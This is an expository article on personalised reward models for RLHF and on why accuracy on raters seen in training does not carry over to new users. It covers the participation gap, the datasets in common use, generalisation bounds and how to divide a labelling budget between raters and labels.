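# Learning personalised preferences that carry over to users not seen in training

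## Preference data, reward models and the people behind them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn a large language model into an assistant that people want to use. People compare the model's responses and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by scoring each response. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summarising Reddit posts, and their judges preferred the resulting summaries to those the posters had written.

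An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every reader. A personalised reward model scores it separately for each reader, because people differ in preferences such as how long an answer should be. The model is trained on choices made by raters, but most of the people who later use it will have contributed nothing to that data. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, call it impractical to collect choices from every potential user in advance. The model must therefore work for new users with few or no examples of their choices.

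### Comparisons and rewards

The raw material is the pairwise comparison: one prompt, two responses A and B, and one person's choice between them. The reward model turns each response into a number, r(A) or r(B). To connect the numbers with the choice, this research mostly relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

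Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the further r(A) rises above r(B), the closer the probability comes to 100%.

Suppose Ana asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. Response A explains six steps and response B is a single line. The reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts a 69% probability that Ana will choose A. The standard training penalty for bad predictions is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to Ana's actual choice. If she picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If she picks B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69 either way, which is chance level. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss.

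Even a perfect model does not reach zero loss. If Ana would choose A in 69 out of 100 such cases, a model that predicts exactly 69% still has an average loss of 0.62, because Ana is not consistent. Many papers instead report accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward. Random guessing gives 50%.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten to both leaves the prediction unchanged. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that comparisons therefore carry no information about the scale of rewards, and the learned rewards of two people can be on very different scales.

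### Why model people separately

The Bradley-Terry formula can represent one person whose choices vary, but not two people who consistently disagree. A pooled model is trained on everyone's choices without distinguishing between people. If half of the raters choose the detailed answer nine times in ten and the other half choose the concise one nine times in ten, a pooled model fits the data best by predicting 50%, which is wrong for both halves. Its loss is 0.69, the level of chance, while a model with the right prediction for each half would have a loss of 0.33. Poddar and colleagues use much the same example to argue that a single reward averages preferences that can't sensibly be averaged.

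*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study by Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, gives the example of a subjective question where 51% of people prefer the first answer and 49% prefer the second. A system that cannot tell people apart can either always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half of the time.

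They go on to treat the choice as a game. The player picks a response and then meets a person drawn at random from the user distribution, the probability distribution that supplies both raters and new users. Write p(h) for the probability that person h prefers A, and E for the average over people. The best plan is to pick whichever response is more popular overall, which succeeds with probability max(E p(h), 1 − E p(h)). Now change the rules so that the player meets the person first. The best plan becomes to pick whatever that person is likelier to prefer, and

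E max(p(h), 1 − p(h)) ≥ max(E p(h), 1 − E p(h)).

A player who knows the person can still give everyone the popular response, and will depart from it only when that helps. In the 51/49 case, if people always choose their favourite, success rises from 51% to 100%. If they choose it only 80% of the time, success rises from 50.6% to 80%.

The gain from knowing the person depends on how people's preferences divide. When everyone leans the same way, the two sides of the inequality are equal and there is no gain. When firm opinions split 95 to 5, the gain is at most five percentage points. The inequality also assumes that p(h) is known exactly. A real model has to estimate it, and a poor estimate can leave a person worse off than the popular answer would have.

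### How the data arise

Discussing generalisation requires an account of where the data come from. Barreto and colleagues describe a process that first draws a person from the user distribution, then draws n comparisons for that person. Each comparison consists of a prompt of the kind this person writes, two responses, and the person's choice between them. Repeating this for N people gives N × n recorded choices, or labels. Because the prompts also depend on the person, a new user can write about unfamiliar subjects as well as have unfamiliar tastes.

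Labels from one person are not independent draws from the population. Suppose we want to estimate what share of people like long answers, and everyone holds firmly to one side. Ten raters with 100 comparisons each produce 1,000 labels, but only ten people's answers to that question. If the population is split about evenly, the estimate is typically off by about 16 percentage points, the same as if each of the ten had made only one comparison. With a thousand raters making one comparison each, it is typically off by 1.6 points. Standard results in learning theory assume independent draws, so they do not apply to this kind of data without modification.

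Unlike a pooled model, a personalised model needs every label to carry a code for the rater who gave it. The code need not identify anyone, and Barreto and colleagues consider this a light requirement because whoever collects the labels already has the information.

### Shared parameters and user weights

One could train a separate reward model for each person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this method among others. In theory it is ideal when a person supplies enough data, but few people will, and it provides no starting point for a new user.

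The common solution is to divide the model in two. Most of its parameters are shared by all users, and a few, the user weights, belong to one person. Three groups arrived at the same simple version at about the same time: Barreto and colleagues, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. The shared parameters compute d reward features, which are learned scores of a response. The reward for person h is a weighted sum of them:

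r_h(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … + w_dφ_d(A)

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the features, which are the same for everybody, and w₁ to w_d are the weights of person h. In the wine stain example with two features, detail and warmth, response A scores 2 higher than B on detail and 1 lower on warmth. Ana's weights are 0.5 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, so the difference in reward is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, and the prediction is 69% for A, as before. Ben likes warmth as much as Ana does but dislikes detail, so his weights are −0.3 and 0.2. His difference is −0.8, and the prediction for him is 31%. In a trained model, the features are whatever scores help to predict the raters' choices, and they don't come with convenient names like these.

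Training fits the features and all the raters' weights together. When a new user gives k labels, adaptation then fits only that user's d weights and keeps the features fixed. This makes adaptation an ordinary logistic regression, in which the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In one of the models that Barreto and colleagues test, the shared part is a language model with about two billion parameters, while each person has 32 weights.

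Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so their model would need a separate feature, such as brevity, to represent Ben's dislike of detail. Poddar and colleagues replace the fitted weights with a short code, which a second network produces from the user's labels. The reward model takes this code as input along with the response.

### What "unseen user" can mean

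Three different prediction tasks go under the heading of generalisation in this literature.

In the seen-user case, a rater who already has weights compares new responses to a new prompt. Barreto and colleagues call success at this intra-user generalisation, as opposed to inter-user generalisation, which extends to anyone in the user distribution.

In **zero-shot prediction for a new user**, the person has given no feedback from which to set weights, so the model has to fall back on something generic. For example, in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one all-purpose user code alongside the individual ones and use it for people outside the training data. A pooled model treats every user this way.

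To test prediction for a new user after k labels, the user first makes a few choices, which serve as the labels. Adaptation turns these choices into weights, which are then tested on further comparisons by the same person.

Results for "unseen users" are usually for the task with k labels. Cai and colleagues, for example, explain in a footnote that their unseen users are absent from training but supply a few examples at test time. Bose and colleagues use an average of under four labels per new user in one test, Barreto and colleagues use between 10 and 50 in several, and Dong and colleagues use 30, 100 and 300. Few users would make 300 comparisons before getting any benefit, so results with that many labels are weak evidence of how well a method would work on someone's first day with an assistant. A model's success with its own raters is even weaker evidence, since it can predict them well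 and fail with everyone else.

### The recurring datasets

Four datasets turn up again and again, and real individuals made the choices in only two of them, PRISM and Reddit TL;DR.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four responses at the start of each conversation, and rated every response on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Each of the 68,371 ratings has a pseudonymous code for the participant, and any two ratings for the same prompt can serve as a comparison. Participants did not rate responses to each other's prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues, whose method needs several people's judgements on the same material, could not use the data directly. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because two participants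 may seem to differ in taste when they only asked about different things.

Stiennon and colleagues built the Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset and report 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Dong and colleagues count about 179,000 samples in the version they use. The researchers who built the dataset hired workers to compare the summaries and trained them to judge as they did themselves. Bose and colleagues find only 40 workers with at least 50 labels, and those 40 average about 4,000 each.

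Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 instructions with four responses to each. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so the dataset contains no human choices. Barreto and colleagues kept the texts and constructed their own users. They computed 13 features of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and defined a user by a like (+1) or dislike (−1) for each feature. This gives 8,192 possible users, and the experiments test on 500 who were not used in training.

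*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from leading models of the time. Zollo and colleagues scored every response with ten existing reward models, which had learned from the pooled choices of many people. Each simulated user is a random mixture of the ten, and one setting controls whether users cluster around single reward models or resemble each other. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users faithfully represent human behaviour.

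Constructed users are cheap, and any number of them can judge the same pair, but the researcher decides how they differ. In both UltraFeedback with constructed users and PersonalLLM, a user's reward is a weighted sum of a few scores. Reward-feature models make the same assumption about people.

The sizes also differ greatly. This is how Bose and colleagues divided the three datasets that they used:

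| Data | Raters (N) | Labels per rater (n) | New users | Labels per new user (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 | 3.84 on average | 643 | 3.87 on average |
| Reddit TL;DR | 20 | 100 or 150 | 20 | 50 |
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 | 45 | 1,000 | 9 |

Of the two datasets labelled by real people, PRISM has many raters but very few labels from each, while Reddit TL;DR has many labels from a small group of raters.

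## Why low loss on seen users does not ensure low loss on a new one

A reward model can predict badly because the comparison is new or because the person is new. Distinguishing these causes requires three different averages of the same log loss.

### Three losses and two gaps

Write θ for the shared parameters, wᵢ for the user weights of rater i, and ℓ(θ, w; z) for the log loss on a comparison z. Training loss is the average over the N × n labels in the training data, where zᵢⱼ is the j-th comparison of rater i:

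L_train = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(θ, wᵢ; zᵢⱼ)

Seen-user loss keeps the same raters but gives them fresh comparisons. Dᵢ is the distribution that supplies rater i's comparisons, and E stands for an average over it:

L_seen = (1/N) Σᵢ E over z from Dᵢ of ℓ(θ, wᵢ; z)

New-user loss replaces the raters too. It averages over people h from the user distribution, and over each person's comparisons:

L_new = E over h, and over z from D_h, of ℓ(θ, w_h; z)

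Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

L_new = L_train + (L_seen − L_train) + (L_new − L_seen).

The first bracket is the out-of-sample gap and the second is the participation gap. Both names come from *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021). In federated learning, many phones or other devices train one model together while each keeps its own data. Most devices never take part in training, so their owners are effectively new users.

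Suppose a model has a training loss of 0.35, a seen-user loss of 0.45 and a new-user loss of 0.69. The out-of-sample gap is 0.10 and the participation gap is 0.24. The model's predictions for new users are no better than chance, although its training loss is about half the chance level. Small gaps don't guarantee good predictions either, since both gaps are zero for a model that always predicts 50%.

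### A table with one row per rater

A model could store, under each rater's ID, a correct record of that person's choice between every possible pair of responses. If raters always make the same choice when shown the same pair, the model's training loss and seen-user loss are both zero. But it has no record for a new user's ID, so it makes no prediction for that person and new-user loss is undefined. The formula for L_new contains the weights w_h, and training sets these only for raters, so a further rule is needed to set them for everyone else.

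The choice of rule can matter more than anything in the table. Suppose every comparison is between a long and a short summary, 70% of people always choose the long one, and the raters split in the same proportion.

| Rule for a new user | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 50% every time | 50% | 0.69 |
| Copy the row of a random rater | 58% | infinite |
| Predict the share of raters who chose each response | 70% | 0.61 |
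| Ask for one label and copy a rater who agrees with it | 100% | 0 |

The second loss is infinite because whenever the copied row is wrong, it gives the new user's actual choice a probability of zero. The stored table is the same in all four cases.

Published methods contain such rules too. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces P-DPO, which stores a code for each rater, made up of a shared code plus a personal offset. Every new user gets the shared code alone. To train the shared code, the method also runs each comparison through the model with the rater's ID removed. This resembles the third rule in the table above.

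In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) use real labels to show the effect of IDs, though their labels are ratings of single texts. They collected 147,297 judgements by 2,614 people of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was, and trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. Adding the rater's ID to the input improved predictions substantially when the test used new texts and raters seen in training. When the test used new raters, the improvement inevitably disappeared, because their IDs had never occurred in training.

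Describing each rater by age, gender, race and education also helped with raters seen in training, though less than IDs did, and gave a negligible benefit with new ones. The benefit came mainly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so the description in effect identified them. A model can therefore memorise individuals even without an ID column.

### Where the participation gap comes from

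Suppose we fix a model, including its rule for setting user weights, before recruiting any raters. The raters are then a random sample on which to test it. They may be easier or harder to predict than the population, so the participation gap can be positive or negative, but it averages zero over repeated recruitment.

Fitting a model to a sample of raters can make its loss lower on them than on a new user. For example, a pooled model might have a single parameter q, the probability it gives to the longer of two summaries. We fit it to ten raters recruited from a population in which half the people always choose the longer summary and half always choose the shorter one.

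| | Seven of ten prefer long | Three of ten prefer long |
|---|---|---|
| q fixed at 0.7 beforehand | gap = 0.78 − 0.61 = 0.17 | gap = 0.78 − 0.95 = −0.17 |
| q fitted to the raters | gap = 0.78 − 0.61 = 0.17 | gap = 0.78 − 0.61 = 0.17 |

The two samples are equally likely, so the fixed model's gaps cancel. The fitted model sets q to 0.7 in one case and 0.3 in the other, matching whichever raters happened to be recruited. If s is the share of recruited raters who prefer long summaries, the fitted model's gap is (s − 0.5) × ln(s / (1 − s)), which is never negative. More labels from the same ten people would not help, since the gap on new labels from those people is already zero.

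The loss on seen users equals the loss on new users if everyone has the same distribution of comparisons and choices. Yuan and colleagues prove this by showing that both losses are then averages over that distribution, whatever the parameters are.

The proof by Yuan and colleagues concerns a model with the same parameters for everybody. In a personalised model, seen and new users can also differ in how many labels their weights are based on. If a seen user has 100 labels and a new user has ten, the new user's weights are noisier even if their tastes are identical. For models that adapt to each person, Yuan and colleagues suggest comparing the two groups after adaptation. This comparison is fairest when both groups adapt with the same number of labels.

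### Measuring how much a model reveals about its raters

If the gap in loss between seen and new users comes from fitting to particular raters, it should be small for a model that depends little on who those raters were. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (Wang, Long and Mao, 2025) turns this idea into a bound on the gap. It uses a thought experiment in which N pairs of people are recruited and a coin toss decides which member of each pair becomes a rater. The bound depends on how much the trained model reveals about the coin tosses to an observer who also sees the data from both members of every pair.

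Conditional mutual information, written I, measures the answer. It is zero if the model reveals nothing, and each fair toss can contribute at most ln 2, or 0.69. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the average participation gap satisfies

|participation gap| ≤ √(2 × I(model; who took part) / N).

A second set of coin tosses decides which of each rater's comparisons go into training. It gives a matching bound on the other gap:

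|out-of-sample gap| ≤ √(2 × I(model; which comparisons) / (N × n)).

A model fixed in advance contains no information about who took part, so the first bound is zero. Every toss can be recovered from the ID table, so its information is 0.69 × N and the bound is 1.18, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. If everyone shares one distribution, the participation term drops out.

The bound also connects generalisation with privacy. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how far one participant's data can change the outcome of training. Wang and colleagues prove that this limit also caps both gaps, because it restricts what the model can reveal. It would also make it hard to store a detailed row for each rater.

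In experiments on two image datasets, versions of the bound that are easier to compute came close to the measured gap. The theory covers a single model that serves everyone, so it does not directly apply to a reward model that sets new weights from each user's labels. To cover that case, the theory would have to use the loss after adaptation.

Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, extend the analysis from two levels to any number. For example, one could draw countries, then people within them, then comparisons. Each level adds a gap, and the highest levels matter most because one draw there affects a large part of the dataset. In this example, a dataset with a thousand raters could still contain only two draws at the country level.

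### The 91% and the 55% on Reddit TL;DR

A gap in reported accuracy is often large and can have several causes, as one comparison on Reddit TL;DR illustrates. Li and colleagues took the ten workers with the most labels and replaced their actual choices with artificial ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, trained their method of the same name on these artificial preferences and compared the results with the published ones. PAL represents each person as a mixture of a few typical users, in this case two.

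| Model | Seen users | New users | Labels per new user (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 58.91% | 55.37% | 0 |
| P-DPO | 91.04% | 55.34% | 0 |
| PAL-A-Large | 90.00% | 73.39% | 10 |
| PAL-B-Large | 92.82% | 91.63% | 10 |

P-DPO does very well on the users it was trained on, but no better than the pooled model on new users. Chen and colleagues report that PAL is 36 percentage points more accurate than P-DPO on new users (91.63% against 55.34%). But PAL had ten labels from each new user, while P-DPO had none and treated all new users alike.

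No method could have done well without feedback from new users, which P-DPO lacked. In Li and colleagues' test data, new users who preferred longer summaries made 7,237 of the 11,373 comparisons. Always picking the longer summary would have scored 64%, which is the ceiling without feedback because nothing identifies the users in the minority. P-DPO fell about eight points short of that ceiling. This is a fair criticism of the method, but most of the 36-point gap reflects the ten labels.

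Chen and colleagues also used different people as test users. They chose 31 other workers and randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries. Ten labels are also more than needed here, since one reliable choice shows whether a person prefers longer summaries. Raising the number from 10 to 100 improved PAL-B-Large's accuracy only from 91.63% to 91.97%.

The two versions of PAL make a better comparison of methods because they were tested on the same new users, with the same number of labels from them. The versions differ in how they represent a person's preferences. Both scored at least 90% on seen users, but PAL-A-Large scored almost 17 points lower on new users, and still reached only 74.39% with 100 labels.

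The results are different for the workers' real choices. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on these choices, and none scored more than 0.6 points lower for new workers than for seen ones. With 100 labels from each worker, PAL scored 56.9% for seen workers and 56.4% for new ones. Its predictions were poor for both groups, although it ran on a smaller language model than most of the other methods. Stiennon and colleagues had trained these workers to judge as the researchers did, so the data are close to the case in which everyone shares one distribution.

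Xu and colleagues also used choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. On this data, Cai and colleagues' method fell from 80.7% on seen users to 77.2% on new ones. Skywork V2, a ready-made reward model with no training on these raters, fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, and none of the trained methods fell by noticeably more. The drop therefore reflects new users who were harder to predict, not a participation gap. Most comparisons of this kind could include a fixed model run on both groups as an easy check.

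### Splitting the data both ways

To estimate all three losses, Yuan and colleagues first set aside some of the people, for example 20%, and then some of each remaining person's data, again perhaps 20%. They train on the rest. They estimate seen-user loss on the held-out data from the people used in training, and new-user loss on the data from the held-out people.

A split by comparison alone puts every person in both training and test. It can estimate training loss and seen-user loss but not new-user loss, so the ID table would get a perfect score. A split by person alone estimates training loss and new-user loss, and the difference between them is the sum of the two gaps. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, this split can't show whether the model memorised individual labels or overfitted to these raters. More labels per rater would help with the first problem, and more raters with the second.

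Personalised reward models need one more data split, so that the labels used to adapt to a new user are not also used for testing. Cai and colleagues split users into equal seen and unseen groups, then split each user's data in half.

Yuan and colleagues applied their split to six tasks, using one model for all clients, as federated learning calls its participants. The networks were small even for 2021, and the results are now mainly of historical interest:

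| Task | Training data | Fresh data, same clients | New clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-10 (handwritten digits) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST-62 (digits and letters) | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
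| Shakespeare (next character) | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Stack Overflow (next word) | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the gaps are falls in percentage points. On CIFAR-100, most of the fall already appears on unseen data from the training clients, and splitting the data only by person would have shown just the total of 45.6 points. On the handwritten digits, the participation gap is the larger one. In the two text tasks, the participation gap grew during training, which suggests that the model was increasingly fitting to the training clients. Very low accuracy also tended to be more common among new clients, which an average conceals.

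These gaps of three points or less are a poor guide to the gaps to expect with preference data. People write a 6 differently but agree that it is a 6. Two people comparing the same responses, however, can give opposite labels and both be right, so a model can be wrong about a new person in more ways.

### When artificial users hide the gap

EMNIST records who wrote each digit, but many datasets don't record who produced each example, so researchers divide the data among invented clients. They often give each client its own mix of classes, such as mostly 3s and 7s, and choose the examples within each class at random. When Yuan and colleagues did this with the EMNIST digits, the invented clients differed more in their mix of digits than the real writers did, yet the participation gap almost disappeared.

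This happens because a real writer has a style that runs through all the digits. An invented client's 6s come from many writers, so a modest number of such clients covers nearly every style. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed a different division, in which a pretrained network groups similar images within each class and an algorithm then matches groups across classes to form clients. On the CIFAR photos, which have no natural owners, this produced a participation gap, while the usual division showed very little. The 3.0 points for CIFAR-100 thus depend on how the researchers built the clients. Wang and colleagues tested their bound on images divided by class, so their experiments may understate the gap among real people.

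Xu and colleagues ran eight methods on PersonalLLM, which simulates each user with a mixture of ten reward models. No method's accuracy differed by more than 0.8 points between seen and new users. The gap could be larger for real people, who may differ in ways that these mixtures do not contain.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether it is better to have more people or more data from each person. They kept the total number of EMNIST digits constant and varied the number of writers, ranging from 5% of the writers with 128 images each to 80% with eight each. Spreading the same amount of data over more writers improved accuracy both on new writers and on new images from the training writers. An image from an additional writer may add a style missing from the training data, whereas another image from an existing writer shows a style already there.

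## The view that more raters are the remedy

Yuan and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits suggests recruiting more raters as a remedy for poor predictions on new users. As in opinion polling, if raters are independent draws from the user distribution, a large enough group will contain every common taste in roughly the right proportion. If 1% of people want their answers in verse, there is an 82% chance that a group of twenty raters includes none of them. A group of 1,000 will include about ten, and the chance that it includes none is below one in 20,000.

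This argument holds whether people's tastes fall into groups, vary along a few dimensions or follow no pattern at all. It also hardly depends on the size of the population, since 1,000 people picked at random represent a country about as well as they represent a city.

### A bound for a fixed model

Barreto and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. Their Proposition 1 concerns a model fixed before anyone supplies a label. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of raters and comparisons,

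|L_new − L_train| ≤ (1/3N) × [g + √(g² + 18gN(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

The left side is the size of the out-of-sample gap and the participation gap added together. On the right, δ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading set of raters. A 5% risk makes g equal to 3.69, and reducing the risk fiftyfold, to 0.1%, only about doubles g, to 7.60.

W is the variance in loss from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people. B is the variance between people's average losses. The formula divides only W by n, because more labels from a rater give a better estimate of that rater's average loss but don't show how well the model predicts anyone else.

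The proposition applies only to losses between 0 and 1, and log loss has no upper limit, so Barreto and colleagues cap it and divide by the cap. With a cap of 4.6, which is the loss when a model gives the actual choice a probability of 1%, the chance-level loss of 0.69 becomes 0.69 / 4.6 = 0.15.

In the population where 70% of people always choose the longer summary, a pooled model that always gives the longer one a probability of 70% has a log loss of 0.36 on every comparison by someone in the majority and 1.20 on every comparison by someone in the minority. Each person's loss never changes, so W is zero and a second label from the same rater adds no information. B is 0.15, or 0.007 after scaling.

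The proof first averages each rater's n losses into one number. Unlike the labels themselves, these N averages are independent draws, and each has variance W/n + B. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, then limits the chance of an error larger than ε to

2 × exp(−Nε² / (2(W/n + B) + 2ε/3)).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

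Suppose W = 0.04, B = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and there is money for 10,000 labels. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the training loss, √((W/n + B)/N), which is the typical size of the error.

| Raters (N) | Labels per rater (n) | Bound on the error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.148 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.148 | 0.022 |

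With twenty raters, the bound is about as large as the loss of a model that guesses. Even unlimited labels from the same twenty people would not noticeably improve it.

The bound exaggerates the problem, though. Even with both variances at zero, it would be 0.123 for twenty raters, because Bernstein's inequality includes an allowance for rare, extreme losses. The typical error is a more realistic guide. It falls by a factor of ten between twenty raters and 10,000, whereas the bound falls by a factor of 24. Most of the improvement comes from the first thousand raters.

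### How to divide a labelling budget

With a fixed total of T = N × n labels, the variance of the training loss is

(W/n + B) / N = (W + nB) / T.

Each extra label per rater adds B to the numerator. In the example, ten labels per rater give 2.8 times the variance of one label per rater, and 500 give about 100 times. Barreto and colleagues conclude that the best division is one label from each of as many raters as possible. They acknowledge that this may not be feasible and treat the result as a guide to the trade-off.

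Recruiting a rater costs money before the first label arrives. If recruiting one rater costs as much as F labels, the variance for a given budget is lowest when each rater gives n = √(F × W/B) labels, a standard formula in survey sampling. With the variances above and F = 25, this gives ten labels per rater. Collecting several labels from each person also matters for a personalised model, because one choice cannot be used both to learn someone's user weights and to test them.

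The two main datasets of human choices still differ clearly when judged by this advice. If W and B were the same in both, the bound would be 0.017 for Bose and colleagues' 643 PRISM participants and 0.148 for their 20 Reddit workers, even though each Reddit worker supplied far more labels.

### From a fixed model to a fitted one

Proposition 1 does not apply to a model that has learned from the labels, because the model with the lowest training loss may just happen to fit these particular raters.

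With a million candidate models, the chance that the raters are misleading about at least one of them is up to a million times the chance for a single model. We can compensate by dividing δ by a million, which increases g from 3.69 to 17.5. With 1,000 raters and ten labels each, the bound rises from 0.011 to 0.029. We have to double this bound because the chosen model may look better than it is while the best candidate looks worse. The chosen model's new-user loss is then at most 0.057 above the best candidate's. With twenty raters and 500 labels each, the same calculation gives 1.22, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

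Real models have continuous parameters, so there are infinitely many candidates. Proposition 2 handles this with a covering number, C. This is the smallest number of representative models such that every candidate has a representative whose loss is within α of its own for every person and comparison. The result is

L_new(fitted) ≤ L_new(best) + 2 × (ε + 2α),

where ε is the bound from Proposition 1 with g = ln(2C/δ), and W and B come from the candidate whose loss varies most. The inequality holds for the most favourable choice of α. Only the logarithm of C matters, so a much larger set of candidates can need only moderately more raters.

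The logarithm can still be enormous. For a model free to make any prediction for any person, Barreto and colleagues prove that

ln C ≤ (possible users) × (possible comparisons) × ln(1/α).

Even if the 8,192 possible users in the constructed population only ever compared one pair of responses, this limit on C would give an informative guarantee only with more than 40,000 raters, about five times the number of possible users. The experiments use at most 100 raters. A tighter limit would not help such a model, because this set of candidates includes the table with one row per rater, which has no prediction for a new ID.

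The solution is to set each person's weights by adaptation instead of treating them as free parameters. Before predicting a comparison, the model computes the person's weights from k of their other labels. The same rule turns labels into weights for everyone, so the candidates differ only in their shared parameters. Having more possible users no longer enlarges the set of candidates, and the new-user loss in Proposition 2 becomes the loss after adaptation.

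Barreto and colleagues point out that the bound then applies if the model also works this way during training. In their experiments, however, the raters' weights are free parameters during training, so the repaired bound does not directly cover the models they tested. It also would not give a useful number for those models, because ln C usually grows with the number of shared parameters, and these models have about two billion.

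Proposition 4 gives a better guarantee for a much simpler model, a logistic regression whose input joins an embedding of the user to embeddings of the prompt and the responses. An embedding is a list of numbers that describes something. If R limits the size of the model's weights and no embedding is longer than 1, the fitted model's new-user loss exceeds the best possible by at most

2R/√N + 3√(g/2N) + the bound from Proposition 1, with g = ln(6/δ).

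The limit does not depend on the number of possible users. With R = 5 and the same variances as before, it is 0.48 for 1,000 raters with ten labels each and 0.15 for 10,000 raters with one label each. But this model could hardly personalise anything. It only adds up the parts of its input, so a user's embedding shifts the prediction by the same amount whatever the two responses are, and the model could not represent, for example, Ana liking detail and Ben disliking it.

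### When a personalised model needs more raters

Any pooled model is also a personalised model that treats everyone alike, so the set of personalised candidates is larger and has a larger covering number. Barreto and colleagues use Proposition 2 to show that if everyone has the same preferences, the larger set brings no benefit and generally increases the amount of data needed.

When people disagree, the best personalised model can have both a lower loss and a smaller B than the best pooled one. In the population split 70 to 30, a personalised model that correctly identifies each person's side has the same low loss for everyone, so B falls to zero. Estimating that model's loss would then take fewer raters, but learning the model might still take more, because there are more candidate models to choose from.

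### People are not items

Researchers who study annotation budgets often ask how many labels each item (one text or one comparison) should have. The number of raters is a separate choice. In DICES 350, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. In the Stanford toxicity dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments, with five ratings per comment. DICES 350 has far more labels per item than the Stanford dataset but far fewer raters.

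The recommended number of ratings per item depends on the purpose. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between two models and found that as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. They treated the ratings as anonymous, so their advice concerns the number of ratings, not the number of people. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, predicted how one rater would label the emotion in an utterance from other raters' labels. On one set of conversations, the first label reduced the loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221, which favours fewer labels on more items. Neither result shows whether a budget should go to twenty people or 10,000.

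*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers resampled real ratings to simulate comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one, and recorded how many ratings were needed for a statistically significant result. In the toxicity dataset, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, but 2,500 when it kept the same raters throughout a batch. For several other measures, the number doubled.

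B has this effect in the budget formula. With W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, 20 labels per rater give 4.8 times the variance of one label per rater, close to the fivefold increase for accuracy. The match is rough because Pandita and colleagues tried only a few widely spaced budgets. Their study is also about evaluating models, not training them.

### Evidence from training

Barreto and colleagues trained reward-feature models on 20 to 100 constructed raters and found that accuracy on new users rose with the number of raters. Error on the training raters also tended to rise, since the model had to fit more people at once. But each rater supplied about the same number of labels, so the models trained on 100 raters had about five times as many labels as those trained on 20. The experiment therefore supports collecting more data from more people, but it does not test how to divide a fixed number of labels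 among raters.

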